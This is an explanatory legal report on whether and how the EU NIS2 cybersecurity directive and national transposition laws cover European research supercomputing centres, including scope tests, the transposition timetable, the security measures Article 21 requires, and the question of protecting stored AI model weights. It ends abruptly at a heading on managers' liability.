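# NIS2 and national cybersecurity law for research supercomputing centres

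## What NIS2 is and why it matters to research supercomputers

NIS2 is the European Union's main law on the cybersecurity of organisations that other people depend on, such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers. Formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), it requires these organisations to manage the risks to their computer systems and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Its lists of sectors do not mention supercomputers, but some research supercomputing centres fall under the law because the lists include another of their activities or the type of organisation they are. Others do not, and whether a centre is covered can depend on which country it is in.

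### Who runs these machines and who uses them

A research supercomputing centre is an organisation that runs large shared computers mainly for publicly funded research. Ownership varies. The Finnish state and the country's higher education institutions jointly own CSC, a non-profit company that operates the LUMI machine in Kajaani. The centre at Stuttgart is part of a university, while the one at Garching, near Munich, belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities. The Barcelona centre is a consortium of the Spanish government, the Catalan government and a technical university. Some of the largest machines belong wholly or partly to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers together with member states. A national organisation, called the hosting entity, houses and operates each of these machines. These differences in legal form matter when deciding which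 category of NIS2 a centre belongs to.

A research group applies for computing time, and if a panel approves the application, the group's members receive accounts. Most users never visit the centre. They connect over the internet to a login node, a front-end computer that all users share, and submit a job, which is a script specifying which program to run, on how many processors and for how long. Scheduling software keeps the job in a queue until enough processors are free, runs it, and frees the processors for the next project when the job ends or its time runs out.

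Projects share storage simultaneously instead of taking turns with it. One very large file system usually serves the whole machine and holds the data of hundreds of projects. The main barrier between one group and another's files is a set of access permissions, which users can partly change and sometimes get wrong. A large centre has thousands of account holders, who keep their passwords and login keys on laptops the centre does not manage. In May 2020 intruders used stolen credentials to break into several European centres. Centres including Jülich, Garching, Stuttgart and Edinburgh cut off their users during the clean-up, some for more than a week.

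Scientists have long used these computers to study climate, physics and chemistry, and more recently to train language models. In 2022 an international team trained BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, on the Jean Zay machine near Paris. The Finnish company Silo AI and the University of Turku trained the Poro model on LUMI. The Barcelona centre has built models for Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician on MareNostrum 5, and Swiss universities trained Apertus on Alps in Lugano. These models are modest next to those of the leading commercial laboratories, but they are the main publicly funded effort for several European languages, and they exist because a public computer was available.

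### Model weights and checkpoints

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random values and adjusts them over weeks until the model predicts text well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and retrain it to remove the developer's restrictions, and nobody can recall the copy. At two bytes per number, BLOOM's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit network link at full speed can transfer in five minutes.

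A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, made during or after training. Training programs save checkpoints at regular intervals because jobs reach their time limits and processors fail. Without a recent copy, weeks of work would be lost. A checkpoint for resuming a run also holds the internal state of the training process, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. A long run can leave dozens of these files on the shared file system.

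How much a theft would matter depends on the model. Developers of publicly funded models often publish the finished weights, so a thief would gain little by stealing them. Theft would matter more if the model were a checkpoint from before the safety work, or one that a company trains on the same machine and plans to sell. It would also matter more if researchers had fine-tuned the model on patient records, since models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

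### From the 2016 directive to NIS2

A directive is an EU law that requires governments to achieve a result by a deadline. Each member state then passes national law to do so, a step known as transposition. A Finnish or German centre's duties therefore come from Finnish or German law, and a national authority cannot enforce the directive against a centre until its country has transposed it. NIS2 sets only minimum requirements, and Article 5 lets member states require a higher level of security. Similar centres can therefore face different rules in two countries that have both transposed the directive correctly.

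NIS stands for network and information systems. NIS2 replaced the original NIS directive of 2016, which covered seven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The 2016 directive also put lighter duties on online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. *A Systematic Literature Review on the NIS2 Directive* (Ruohonen, 2024) describes the 2016 directive as limited to energy and transport, but that was the scope of a 2008 directive on critical infrastructure.

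Under the 2016 rules, each government named its "operators of essential services" individually, and some named far more than others. NIS2 mostly replaces this with a general rule that covers organisations of listed types if they are at least medium-sized, which broadly means fifty staff or more. In France, the pending bill would raise the number of covered organisations from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, according to *Cybersécurité* (2026), a report by the French parliament's television channel, LCP.

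The listed types appear in two annexes. Annex I covers eleven sectors of high criticality, including energy, transport, health, public administration and digital infrastructure. Annex II adds seven others, such as postal services, food, waste management and research. Cloud computing and data centre services count as digital infrastructure, in Annex I. Universities appear in neither annex, but Article 2(5) lets a member state apply the directive to education institutions, "in particular where they carry out critical research activities".

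NIS2 divides the organisations it covers into essential and important entities. Essential entities are mainly large organisations in Annex I sectors, but some organisations qualify whatever their size, such as central government bodies and those a state has identified as critical under NIS2's companion directive on resilience. Authorities may inspect an essential entity without waiting for an incident. All other covered organisations are important entities, which authorities supervise mainly after evidence of a breach of duty. A supercomputing centre that counts as a large cloud provider can therefore face the stricter supervision of an essential entity, while one that counts only as a research organisation will normally be an important entity.

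An outsider who wants to know whether NIS2 covers a given centre has to work from the national statute and from what the centre itself has said. Article 3 gave governments until 17 April 2025 to draw up lists of their essential and important entities, and organisations have to supply their contact details, internet address ranges and sector. But Article 3 does not require governments to publish these lists, and the regular report to the Commission consists largely of numbers per sector.

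Academic work is of limited help here. Ruohonen found 37 peer-reviewed publications that discussed NIS2 more than in passing, most of them from 2024, and sorted them into fifteen settings, which include telecommunications, smart cities and the metaverse but not research computing. The review is two years old and covered only six publishers' databases, so later or more obscure work may exist.

GÉANT, the association of the national research networks that connect Europe's universities, tells its members that their network operations, cloud services and identity federations are within the scope of NIS2. Its guidance, *EU NIS2 Directive* (updated November 2025), adds that a network without formal designation often has to meet comparable standards anyway because it is part of another organisation's supply chain. This matters to supercomputing centres because most of their users connect over these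 networks, and in Finland and the Netherlands a single organisation runs both the national research network and a national supercomputer. However, the guidance overstates the directive's scope by presenting it as covering "research and education" in general. Education institutions as such are covered only where a member state has chosen to include them.

### What the law counts as security

NIS2 defines a system's security in terms of the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of its data and services. An incident is any event that compromises one of these. On a supercomputer, a cooling failure that stops all jobs compromises availability. An intruder who alters a data set compromises its integrity, and one who copies a checkpoint breaches confidentiality even if every job keeps running.

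So the law's terms cover the theft of weights, but such theft fits less well with the law's purpose. Ruohonen observes that criticality in NIS2 refers mostly to "critical societal or economic activities", and the theft of a research model disrupts very little of either. A duty to prevent such disruption may still make a centre harder to steal from, but that would be partly a side effect.

### The transposition timetable

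Member states had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2 into national law, and most were late. In November 2024 the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27, and in May 2025 it sent a further formal warning to 19. Finland's act took effect on 8 April 2025 and Germany's on 6 December 2025, nearly fourteen months after the deadline.

In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU Court of Justice for not transposing NIS2 into national law, as Le Monde Informatique reported on 9 July in *L'UE poursuit la France pour non transposition de la directive NIS 2*. *Bruselas remite a España al Tribunal de Justicia de la UE* (Piñeiro, 2026) notes that the Commission was also suing Spain over a directive on banks' financial buffers. In such cases the Court can order a lump sum and a daily penalty that runs until the country complies.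 The sums may be modest. *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) cites an estimate by the insurance firm Aon that Ireland's exposure is about €2.8 million, plus daily penalties.

The Netherlands acted first. Its lower house had already approved the Cyberbeveiligingswet, the Dutch transposition act, in April 2026, and the upper house followed. Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August* reported that around 8,000 organisations would have new duties. The act has applied since 15 August 2026, as Gemeente.nu's *Cyberbeveiligingswet van kracht* (2026) confirmed when it told municipalities to register with the national cybersecurity centre. Passing the law late removes the reason for a daily penalty but does not automatically end the court case, because the Commission can still ask for a lump sum for the period of delay.

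Ireland's National Cyber Security Bill was still going through parliament when Kitson wrote on 24 August 2026.

France is close to adopting its NIS2 law. On 17 November 2026 the National Assembly passed the bill at first reading by 464 votes to 64, and LCP reported that deputies and senators would now try to agree on a common version. France was then still before the Court. Part of the delay came from a dispute over Article 16, which would forbid the state to make encryption providers build back doors into their products. Le Monde Informatique reports that some members of parliament objected because this would shut the intelligence services out of suspects' messages. The summary of *Cyberattaques à répétition* (Olivier, 2026), dated 28 November, says the Assembly "finalement" adopted the bill, but the word means "at last" and does not imply a final vote. French centres will have no NIS2 duties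 until both chambers have passed the same text and it has entered into force.

Spain's status is harder to determine. In early October 2026 the prime minister called a general election for 29 November, and most bills before the Spanish parliament lapse when it is dissolved. *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), a tally by the Spanish transparency organisation Civio, counted more than 300 initiatives that lapsed in this way. If the government had already sent the NIS2 bill to parliament and the chambers had not finished with it, it lapsed and has to start again. If the bill was still a government draft, it formally survives, but a caretaker government may not submit bills after an election, so it has to wait for a new cabinet. A decree-law would be quicker, because the government issues it first and parliament confirms it afterwards. Spain used one in 2018 to transpose the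 2016 directive.

French and Spanish centres are still subject to older national security rules because their countries are late in transposing NIS2. A research group choosing between machines in Kajaani, Jülich and Barcelona is therefore also choosing between legal regimes, probably without knowing it.

Which research supercomputing centres does NIS2 bind, and under which national law? Where a centre is bound, do its duties include protecting the model weights stored on its disks, does another law such as the EU's AI Act require that protection, or does no law require it?

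## How the directive decides whether a supercomputing centre is covered

NIS2, a European Union directive, covers a centre if it belongs to a type of organisation listed in either annex and is at least medium-sized, or if one of a few special rules applies. Both tests apply to the organisation, not its supercomputer. The directive places its duties on an "entity", which Article 6(38) defines as a natural or legal person able to hold rights and obligations in its own name. A computing department inside a university usually has no legal personality, so the entity is the whole university. A centre that is legally a company or consortium is itself the entity.

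The recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain what the lawmakers meant. Courts use them to interpret an article but not to contradict it. Several points that matter for supercomputing appear only in the recitals.

### Research organisations

The research sector in Annex II rarely covers research computing centres. Article 6(41) defines a research organisation as one whose "primary goal" is applied research or experimental development that it intends to exploit "for commercial purposes". The definition excludes educational institutions.

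Recital 36 of the NIS2 directive takes these terms from the Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook for research statistics. The manual separates basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular use in mind, from applied research, which has a specific practical aim, and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. The NIS2 definition leaves out basic research, so an institute for cosmology or particle physics is outside the category. An occasional patent or spin-off company does not change the institute's primary goal. An institute that does applied work for non-commercial ends, such as flood forecasting for public authorities, is also outside the category. The recital justifies this limit on economic grounds, because organisations that exploit research commercially can be important players in value chains, and a breach at one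 of them can spread to its industrial partners.

A supercomputing centre may also fall outside the directive's definition of a research organisation because it mostly runs the machine, while its users do the research. A centre with a large research staff that licenses software and founds companies could come closer to meeting the definition, but commercial research would have to be its main goal, ahead of the computing service.

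### Universities and the education option

Under Article 2(5), a government may apply the directive to education institutions, "in particular" those that carry out critical research. The directive does not define critical research or limit the option to institutions that do it. A government may therefore include every university, only those with certain laboratories, or none. If it includes any, it also has to decide whether they are essential or important entities, because Article 3 classifies only the types in the annexes and a few other named groups.

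The exclusion of educational institutions applies only to the research category. Nothing in Annex I exempts a university that provides cloud or data centre services, so a university can fall under NIS2 even in a country that never used the option in Article 2(5). Although nearly every university runs shared computers, the option still makes a difference for a university that computes only for itself, because it provides no service to outsiders.

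The directive also does not define "education institution". A university is plainly one, but an academy of sciences that awards no degrees, or a computing institute that several universities own together, could argue that it is or that it is not.

### Public administration and designation

NIS2 covers central government public administration entities whatever their size. It covers regional ones if a risk assessment shows that disruption of their services could have a significant impact. A state-funded centre counts as a public administration entity only if national law recognises it as one and it meets all four conditions in Article 6(35). It must serve the general interest and not have an industrial or commercial character. It must have legal personality or the right to act for a body that has it. It must be mostly publicly funded or under public control. It must also have the power to take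 decisions affecting people's or companies' "rights in the cross-border movement of persons, goods, services or capital".

Many supercomputing centres meet the first three conditions. Hardly any will meet the last, the power to make decisions affecting cross-border rights, since refusing a physicist computing time is not such a decision. Stratix's *NIS2 for NRENs* (2023), a position paper that GÉANT commissioned from the Dutch consultancy, found the status of national research networks uncertain, partly because of the phrase "bodies governed by public law". The condition on cross-border rights, which Stratix does not discuss there, seems harder to meet. Stratix is more certain about the status of a network that is part of a ministry, which makes sense because the ministry is then the entity and does have such powers.

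Article 2(2) waives the size threshold for some organisations, but only if they are "entities of a type referred to in Annex I or II". The waiver applies if, for example, they are the "sole provider in a Member State" of a service essential to critical societal or economic activities, if a failure could affect public safety, or if they have "specific importance at national or regional level" for their sector. A country's only large supercomputer might meet one of these conditions, especially if the weather service runs its forecasts there, but a centre that fits none of the listed types still cannot be covered this way.

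NIS2 also covers every organisation that a state has identified as critical under the companion directive on resilience. The sectors listed in that directive include digital infrastructure but not research. A government could still bring its supercomputing centre under NIS2 by naming it in the national statute, relying on Article 5, which permits national rules that ensure a higher level of security.

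### Is a batch-scheduled supercomputer a cloud?

The remaining way a centre can be covered, and the most important for supercomputing, is as a provider of digital infrastructure. Annex I lists nine types of provider in this sector, including cloud computing and data centre services. DFN (2023), the German research network, pointed out to its members that NIS2 had moved cloud computing into the highly critical group and added data centres. While the 2016 directive was still in force, Walden and Michels (2022) questioned whether all cloud services should count as critical infrastructure. NIS2 does not distinguish between more and less critical cloud services, so a provider of scientific computing cannot avoid coverage by showing that no critical service, such as electricity supply, depends on it.

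Under Article 6(30), a cloud computing service is a "digital service" whose users can administer computing resources on demand and have broad access to them from a distance. The resources must be shareable and come from a "scalable and elastic pool". Recital 33 explains each of these terms.

Supercomputers easily meet the requirements for remote access and shareable resources. Remote access means use over a network from ordinary devices such as laptops, which is how almost everyone reaches a supercomputer. Resources are shareable when many users have common access to a service but the processing "is carried out separately for each user" on the same equipment. A scheduler meets this condition by giving each job its own processors. Restricting logins to approved scientists makes no difference, because the recital includes private and community clouds. The recital also describes distributed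 resources as computers that coordinate "by message passing", which is the standard technique for running one program across thousands of processors.

The criterion of on-demand administration is harder to apply. According to the recital, the term could describe a user's ability to "unilaterally self-provision" capacity such as server time "without any human interaction" by the provider. On a research supercomputer, a panel approves each project at the start. After that, nobody at the centre approves individual jobs, though a job may wait in the queue for hours or days. Commercial cloud companies also vet customers and limit how many graphics processors a new account may use, so prior approval alone does not seem to rule a centre out. The wait is a stronger reason to doubt that the criterion is met, since "on demand" ordinarily means when the user wants it, although the recital sets no maximum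 delay.

Scalable resources are those the provider allocates flexibly "to handle fluctuations in demand". A supercomputer's scheduler moves processors between projects all day, which fits this definition. However, the machine's capacity is fixed, so the queue grows when total demand rises.

Elasticity is the weakest part of the case for coverage. In an elastic pool, the provider supplies and releases resources so as to "rapidly increase and decrease resources available depending on workload". A batch job normally requests a fixed number of processors for a fixed time and cannot obtain more while it runs. Centres also have little spare capacity, because they keep their machines nearly full to avoid wasting public money on idle processors. ISO/IEC 17788, the international standard from which the recital takes its cloud models, describes elastic resources as often appearing unlimited to the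 customer, whereas supercomputer users often have to queue. On the other hand, a project's processors can go from none to several thousand and back within a day, and the definition requires elasticity of the pool rather than of each job.

A regulator could defend either answer on whether a machine that runs only batch jobs provides a cloud computing service. Many centres also offer virtual machines or web-based notebooks that start within seconds, and these easily meet the definition. Offering one such service can bring the whole organisation under the directive, because the duties apply to the entity as a whole. The annexes exclude water distributors for whom drinking water is "a non-essential part of their general activity" and companies for whom waste management is not the principal business, but they contain no similar exception for cloud or data centre providers.

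*When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, from the German association of data protection officers (BvD), notes that German lawmakers also put the wording of the cloud definition into the health insurance code. A court interpreting that wording in a case about patient records could therefore influence how German authorities classify a supercomputer.

### Does anyone pay for the service?

A cloud service must also be a "digital service", which Article 6(23) defines by reference to Directive (EU) 2015/1535. Under that directive, a service is "normally provided for remuneration, at a distance, by electronic means" and at the individual request of the recipient. Most scientists pay nothing for their computing time. If that means there is no remuneration, free academic computing is not a digital service and therefore cannot be a cloud service, even if it is elastic.

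The user does not have to be the one who pays for the service, as the EU Court of Justice held in *Bond van Adverteerders* (1988), a case about cable television. In *Smits and Peerbooms* (2001), it treated hospital care as a paid service because sickness funds paid the hospitals, even though they paid flat rates. In *Papasavvas* (2014), it ruled that a free newspaper website funded by advertising can be a service under the definition that NIS2 now uses, which was then in an earlier directive.

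The Court treats public education differently. In *Humbel* (1988) it held that courses in the national school system are not services for remuneration, because the state provides them as part of its duties towards the population and pays for them mainly from public funds. Charging pupils a fee towards running costs did not change this. In *Wirth* (1993) the Court applied the same reasoning to universities funded essentially by public money.

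Research computing falls between schools and hospitals in how it is funded. A ministry that gives a centre a lump sum to serve all eligible scientists funds it much as a state funds a school. A research council that pays a set price per processor hour for each project it approves acts more like a sickness fund paying a hospital. A company that buys computing time is clearly paying remuneration.

Supporters of wide coverage can also rely on the word "normally", though this argument is weaker than it looks. They can say that computing time is normally a paid service because commercial providers sell it, even if a particular provider gives it away. But private schools also charge fees, and their existence did not make state schooling a paid service.

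The Court of Justice does not appear to have applied these cases to a supercomputer. Under the existing judgments, free academic computing funded by a lump-sum grant is probably not a digital service, but a centre that regularly bills outside customers probably does provide one. EU state-aid rules can disregard commercial use of a research facility if it is ancillary and takes up no more than a fifth of yearly capacity, but NIS2 contains no similar allowance. Some centres already have price lists, such as the *Dienstleistungskatalog* (service and fee catalogue) of LRZ in Garching. It includes housing for researchers' equipment, AI systems and, for 2026, backup of other institutions' Microsoft 365 data. *Humbel* shows that charging a fee does not settle whether an activity is a service, but that case concerned schooling, which has little in common with backup for outside institutions.

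### Data centre services and the in-house exception

A centre that is not a cloud provider may still provide a data centre service. The definition of a data centre service does not require elasticity, and it refers to a "service", not a "digital service", so the remuneration test does not apply through Article 6(23). A centre could still argue that EU law generally understands services as paid ones, but the definition does not expressly require payment.

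Article 6(31) defines a data centre service as one that encompasses structures for the "centralised accommodation, interconnection and operation" of equipment "providing data storage, processing and transport services", together with the power supply and environmental control. A supercomputer hall fits the physical description, but it is less clear what the service must provide to customers. In the industry, the term often means housing, where customers bring their own servers and rent space, electricity and cooling, but people who submit jobs to a supercomputer don't rent any of these.

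The text better supports the wider reading, under which processing data for others in such a building is enough. The definition mentions processing, and according to recital 35, lawmakers included data centres outside the cloud category to manage "all the risks" to network and information systems. Under the housing-only reading, a large computing service could meet neither the cloud definition nor the data centre definition because its users have to queue. A centre that also houses other institutions' servers meets the data centre definition on either reading. If it also administers those servers, it may be a managed service provider, which is another type in Annex I.

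Recital 35 leaves out "in-house corporate data centres" that an organisation owns and runs "for its own purposes". Although the recital says "corporate", the reason for the exception applies just as well to a university machine that serves only the university's own staff and students. A national centre cannot qualify by arguing that its statutes make serving the country's scientists its own purpose, because by that logic a commercial data centre, which exists to serve its customers, would also be in-house. An operator that does not own its machine, such as a hosting entity running a supercomputer for the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, cannot use the exception either.

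For a centre with many outside users, the argument about elasticity may therefore decide only whether it is classed as a cloud or a data centre provider. A university whose machine has no outside users can argue strongly that the in-house exception keeps it out of the data centre category and that the absence of remuneration keeps it out of the cloud category.

### Size and public ownership

An organisation of a listed type must also be big enough. NIS2 takes its thresholds from the *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003*, which defines small and medium-sized enterprises. An organisation is at least medium-sized if it has 50 staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It is large if it has 250 staff, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. Staff are counted as full-time equivalents over a year, and an organisation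 changes size class only after two consecutive accounting periods on the other side of a ceiling.

The financial criteria matter because supercomputers are expensive but need few staff. A 30-person company that owns a €40 million machine and sells €12 million of computing time a year is medium-sized. If a public grant funded the same company instead, it might stay below the threshold, because turnover ordinarily means sales.

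Under Article 3(4) of the recommendation, an enterprise cannot normally count as small or medium-sized if public bodies control 25 per cent or more of it. In NIS2, this rule could have made every state-owned company on the lists a large enterprise, even one with ten employees, and made those of an Annex I type essential entities. Article 2(1) of NIS2 therefore excludes the rule. The same article covers "public or private entities", so public ownership does not exempt a centre.

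Under the recommendation, a subsidiary's size includes the full staff and finances of any linked enterprise, such as a majority shareholder. A computing company with 30 employees could therefore count as large because a university with 5,000 employees owns it. Recital 16 of NIS2 lets member states avoid this where it would be disproportionate, in particular where the company's computer systems and services are independent of its owner's.

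A regulator is unlikely to accept that a centre falls outside the size test because it charges nobody. The centre could argue that it is not an enterprise of any size, since the recommendation defines an enterprise as an entity "engaged in an economic activity". But the same reading would exclude some tax-funded hospitals from NIS2, even though health is an Annex I sector and the directive expressly includes public bodies.

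### The national security exclusion

NIS2 does not apply to public administration entities that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. Recital 8 limits this exclusion to entities whose activities are predominantly in those areas. The automatic exclusion will rarely cover a supercomputing centre, even one that does some military work, because such centres are seldom public administration entities.

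Article 2(8) lets governments exempt a specific organisation from the security and reporting duties for its defence or law enforcement activities, or for services it provides exclusively to the excluded public bodies. A centre exempted for its weapons simulations would still have those duties for its climate modelling. The two are hard to separate on a shared machine, because both kinds of job may use the same login nodes and file system.

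### Two centres with identical machines

Suppose two organisations in one country buy the same supercomputer. One is a university with 5,000 employees, whose computing department has 120 staff and no legal personality. Only the university's own researchers and students use the machine, free of charge. The other is a state-owned company with 600 staff. It serves universities across the country under contracts that set a price per processor hour, sells time to industry and offers virtual machines. The country has not used the education option, and neither organisation does defence work.

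| Test | University department | State-owned company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | The university | The company |
| Research organisation | No, because it is an educational institution | No, because its main goal is to provide computing |
| Education option | Available to the state, but not used | Does not apply |
| Cloud computing service | Probably not, because there is no remuneration | Yes for virtual machines, arguable for batch jobs |
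| Data centre service | No, because the machine is in-house | Probably, because it processes data for others |
| Public administration | No power over cross-border rights | No power over cross-border rights |
| Designation as critical | Not possible, because it is not a listed type | Possible but unnecessary |
| Size | Large, but irrelevant without a listed type | Large |
| National security exclusion | Does not apply | Does not apply |
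| Result | Outside NIS2 | Essential entity |

If the university started selling a tenth of its machine time to companies, it would probably become a provider of a listed type. Its size would then be based on the university's 5,000 employees rather than the department's 120, so it would go directly from having no duties under NIS2 to being in the stricter class. The duties of that class would apply to the whole university.

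The university could instead move the department into a separate company. With 120 staff, that company would be medium-sized and an important entity only if national law disregards the university's ownership and the company's own finances stay below the ceilings for a large enterprise. If the government used the education option, the university would be covered even if it sold nothing.

A pending reform could change the 600-person company's class. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in January, would limit essential status under the general size rule to Annex I organisations above the ceilings for "small mid-cap" enterprises. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) sets these ceilings at fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of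 up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster concludes in *Easing the NIS2 Burden* that organisations below the ceilings could at most be important entities.

State ownership complicates this because the small mid-cap definition generally excludes enterprises in which public bodies control 25 per cent or more, and the proposal's amendment to Article 3 leaves that exclusion in place. The company could not, therefore, qualify as a small mid-cap. But the proposed article makes an organisation essential if it "exceed[s] the ceilings", and a company with 600 staff and modest finances does not exceed them. That wording would move it down to the important class, though the recital refers to organisations that "qualify as" small mid-caps, which suggests the company would remain essential. The proposal adds two definitions to Article 6 but does not change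 those of cloud services, data centre services and research organisations, so it would not settle whether a batch machine counts as a cloud service.

### How GÉANT reads the scope

GÉANT wrote its NIS2 guidance for national research networks, but supercomputing centres offer many of the same services. It treats the networks' cloud services as covered by NIS2 and advises each network to confirm its classification with the national authority.

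The Stratix paper is more cautious and expects some networks to be fully covered and others partially or not at all, depending on their size, legal form, ownership and services. It also says networks may be in scope "regardless of size" if they offer any of seven listed services, including cloud computing and data centres. That is too broad for those two services. Article 2(2) automatically waives the size threshold for public communications providers, trust services, domain registries and domain name services, but a small cloud or data centre provider is covered only if it meets one of the criticality criteria.

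Whether a research network is "public" can matter for a supercomputing centre if the same organisation runs both. According to Stratix, the Dutch telecoms regulator made SURFnet, the national research network, register as a public provider in 2007, and a court reversed the decision in 2012. That case arose under older telecoms law, so it does not settle the question under NIS2, but it shows that a dispute over the word "public" can take years to resolve.

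Moens (2025), GÉANT's cybersecurity lead, puts two question marks after "Education" under the heading "In or out of scope?" in the slides *NIS-2 for Research and Education*, and describes the directive's scope as a matter of "National choices". On this point, the slides are closer to the directive's text than GÉANT's general guidance is.

Moens also considers an institution that is out of scope but whose main research partner is covered. The partner has to manage risks in its supply chain, so it will write security requirements into its contracts and research agreements. The university in the example could face such requirements through a contract with a hospital that wants to use its machine. The hospital could enforce them, but a public authority could not, and they would apply only to what the contract covers. In its January proposal, the European Commission plans guidelines on the supply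 chain requirements that covered organisations pass on, partly to stop these organisations from placing undue obligations on suppliers outside the directive.

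## Security measures, audits and penalties for a covered centre

Essential and important entities have the same security duties under NIS2. They differ in how closely an authority may supervise them and how heavily it may fine them.

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the systems an organisation uses for its operations or services. At a covered university, these include the payroll and student record systems as well as the supercomputer. The measures must address every kind of hazard, including fires and cooling pump failures as well as intruders.

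### The ten categories of measures

NIS2 lists ten categories that the security measures must include. The right-hand column of the table gives an example of what each could involve at a supercomputing centre.

| Article 21(2) | Required measures | Example at a centre |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Policies on risk analysis and system security | Working out what a thief could reach from one stolen user account |
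| (b) | Incident handling | Deciding who may shut the login nodes on a Sunday night |
| (c) | Business continuity, including backups and crisis management | Backing up the scheduler's database and practising its recovery |
| (d) | Supply chain security | Controlling the manufacturer's remote access |
| (e) | Security in buying, developing and maintaining systems | Putting security requirements in the tender, then patching the machine |
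| (f) | Procedures for assessing whether the measures work | Testing whether one project can read another's files |
| (g) | Basic cyber hygiene and training | Teaching staff and users to protect their login keys |
| (h) | Policies on cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption | Encrypting file transfers and sensitive project data |
| (i) | Staff security, access control and asset management | Closing accounts when a project ends |
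| (j) | Multi-factor or continuous authentication and secured communications, where appropriate | Asking for a one-time code at login |

The directive leaves details such as password length and patching deadlines to each centre. In setting them, a centre must weigh the risk against the state of the art, relevant standards and the cost. It must also consider its size, its exposure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their "societal and economic impact".

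A supercomputing centre's exposure is high because it has so many remote users. But a week's outage of a machine used for astrophysics does society little harm, so the centre can justify spending less on standby equipment than one that runs the national weather forecast. A centre cannot use proportionality to skip a whole category, because the ten categories are a minimum. The words "where appropriate" apply only to encryption and the tools in category (j).

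### What the Implementing Regulation adds

Centres covered as digital infrastructure have far more detailed duties. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, which Article 21(5) required the Commission to adopt, sets technical requirements for cloud, data centre, managed service and similar providers. It applies without transposition, but it only specifies duties that national NIS2 laws impose, so it has little practical effect in a country that has no such law yet.

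The regulation's annex expands the ten categories into thirteen chapters. A provider must, among other things, keep a register of its direct suppliers, link each user identity to a single person, classify its assets by the protection they need, and test patches before installing them. It must also have its approach to security independently reviewed at planned intervals. Its own staff may do the reviews if they are outside the line of authority of the area they review. Many requirements apply only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", and a provider that relies on those words to leave out a requirement must document why.

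These detailed requirements do not apply to a centre covered only as a research organisation, or as an education institution under national law. Article 21(5) required the Commission to write technical requirements only for the listed digital providers. The Commission may also write them for other organisations, but the 2024 regulation does not cover research. Such a centre must still cover all ten categories, and national law may add detail, but an inspector will have fewer specific points to check. For example, a research institute may not need a documented reason for letting users log in with only a password, although a cloud provider with the same machine would.

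### Applying the rules to a supercomputer

The rules fit best where an organisation, such as a bank, controls both its computers and the people who use them. They fit a supercomputing centre less well because, although it controls the machine, most of its users work for other organisations and bring their own software.

The intruders of May 2020 used stolen credentials, which makes multi-factor authentication an obvious measure. Many scientists log in with an SSH key, a file on their own computer that replaces the password. They can protect the file with a passphrase, but the centre's server cannot check whether they have, so the centre cannot count the key as two factors. It can ask for a one-time code as well, or issue certificates that expire within a day. Automated work is harder to secure because nobody is there to type a code when a script submits jobs. The centre can give the script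 a separate key that works from only one address and for only a few commands.

A centre can easily inventory its hardware, since most of it consists of near-identical nodes bought under one contract. The Implementing Regulation also requires providers to classify information, which is harder because a centre knows how much space a project takes up but often not whether the files hold ocean temperatures or patient records. It can ask applicants to declare sensitive data and put it in separate storage, but this depends on applicants giving honest and well-informed answers.

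**Logging.** Login nodes record connections, and the scheduler records who ran which job, when and on which nodes. These records cover several of the events the annex lists, such as authentication and the use of system resources. They do not show which files a job read. Thousands of processes can open millions of files during one run, and recording every access could slow the file system for all users. The annex bases logging on the provider's risk assessment, so a centre can reasonably keep file-access logs only for its more sensitive storage. Logs about named users are personal data, and data protection law limits how long a centre may keep them.

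**Patching during long runs.** Staff can mark a compute node so that it accepts no new jobs, wait for the current job to finish, and restart the node with updated software. Most centres limit jobs to a few days, so this is usually quick enough. Updating the shared file system or the internal network often requires stopping the whole machine. Staff may also have to delay installing a new operating system kernel until the manufacturer supplies a compatible file system driver.

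The Implementing Regulation requires providers to install security patches within a reasonable time, but they may skip a patch if its disadvantages outweigh the security benefit, as long as they document the reasons and take other precautions. A long training run is a poor reason to delay a patch, because it can resume from its latest checkpoint. The most urgent flaws on a supercomputer are those that let an ordinary user become an administrator, because an attacker can exploit them with any stolen user account. On a web server, the attacker would have to break in first.

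NIS2 requires a centre to consider the weaknesses and security practices of each direct supplier. Only a few companies build large supercomputers, and their engineers often need administrator access for repairs. A centre has the most influence over a manufacturer before signing the contract, which may run for five years or more. If NIS2 starts to apply during the contract, the centre can still restrict and record the engineers' access, but it may have to pay for any new obligation it wants the manufacturer to accept.

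The annex requires providers to detect or prevent the use of malicious and "unauthorised" software. Of its requirements, this one suits research supercomputing centres least. An office can comply with a list of approved programs, but such a list would make much of the research at these centres impossible. Scientists write and compile their own programs, and they download packages that in turn download hundreds of others.

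A centre can instead authorise users to run any software within limits. It can deny them administrator rights, cut compute nodes off from the internet and look for known malware or signs of cryptocurrency mining. The annex does not define "unauthorised", so this reading seems defensible, though an authority could disagree. These limits protect the machine and other projects better than they protect the user who installed the software, because a malicious package can read everything that user can read. The supply chain duty hardly helps either, because it concerns the centre's direct suppliers, not the volunteers who maintain the packages users download.

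### What managers are liable for

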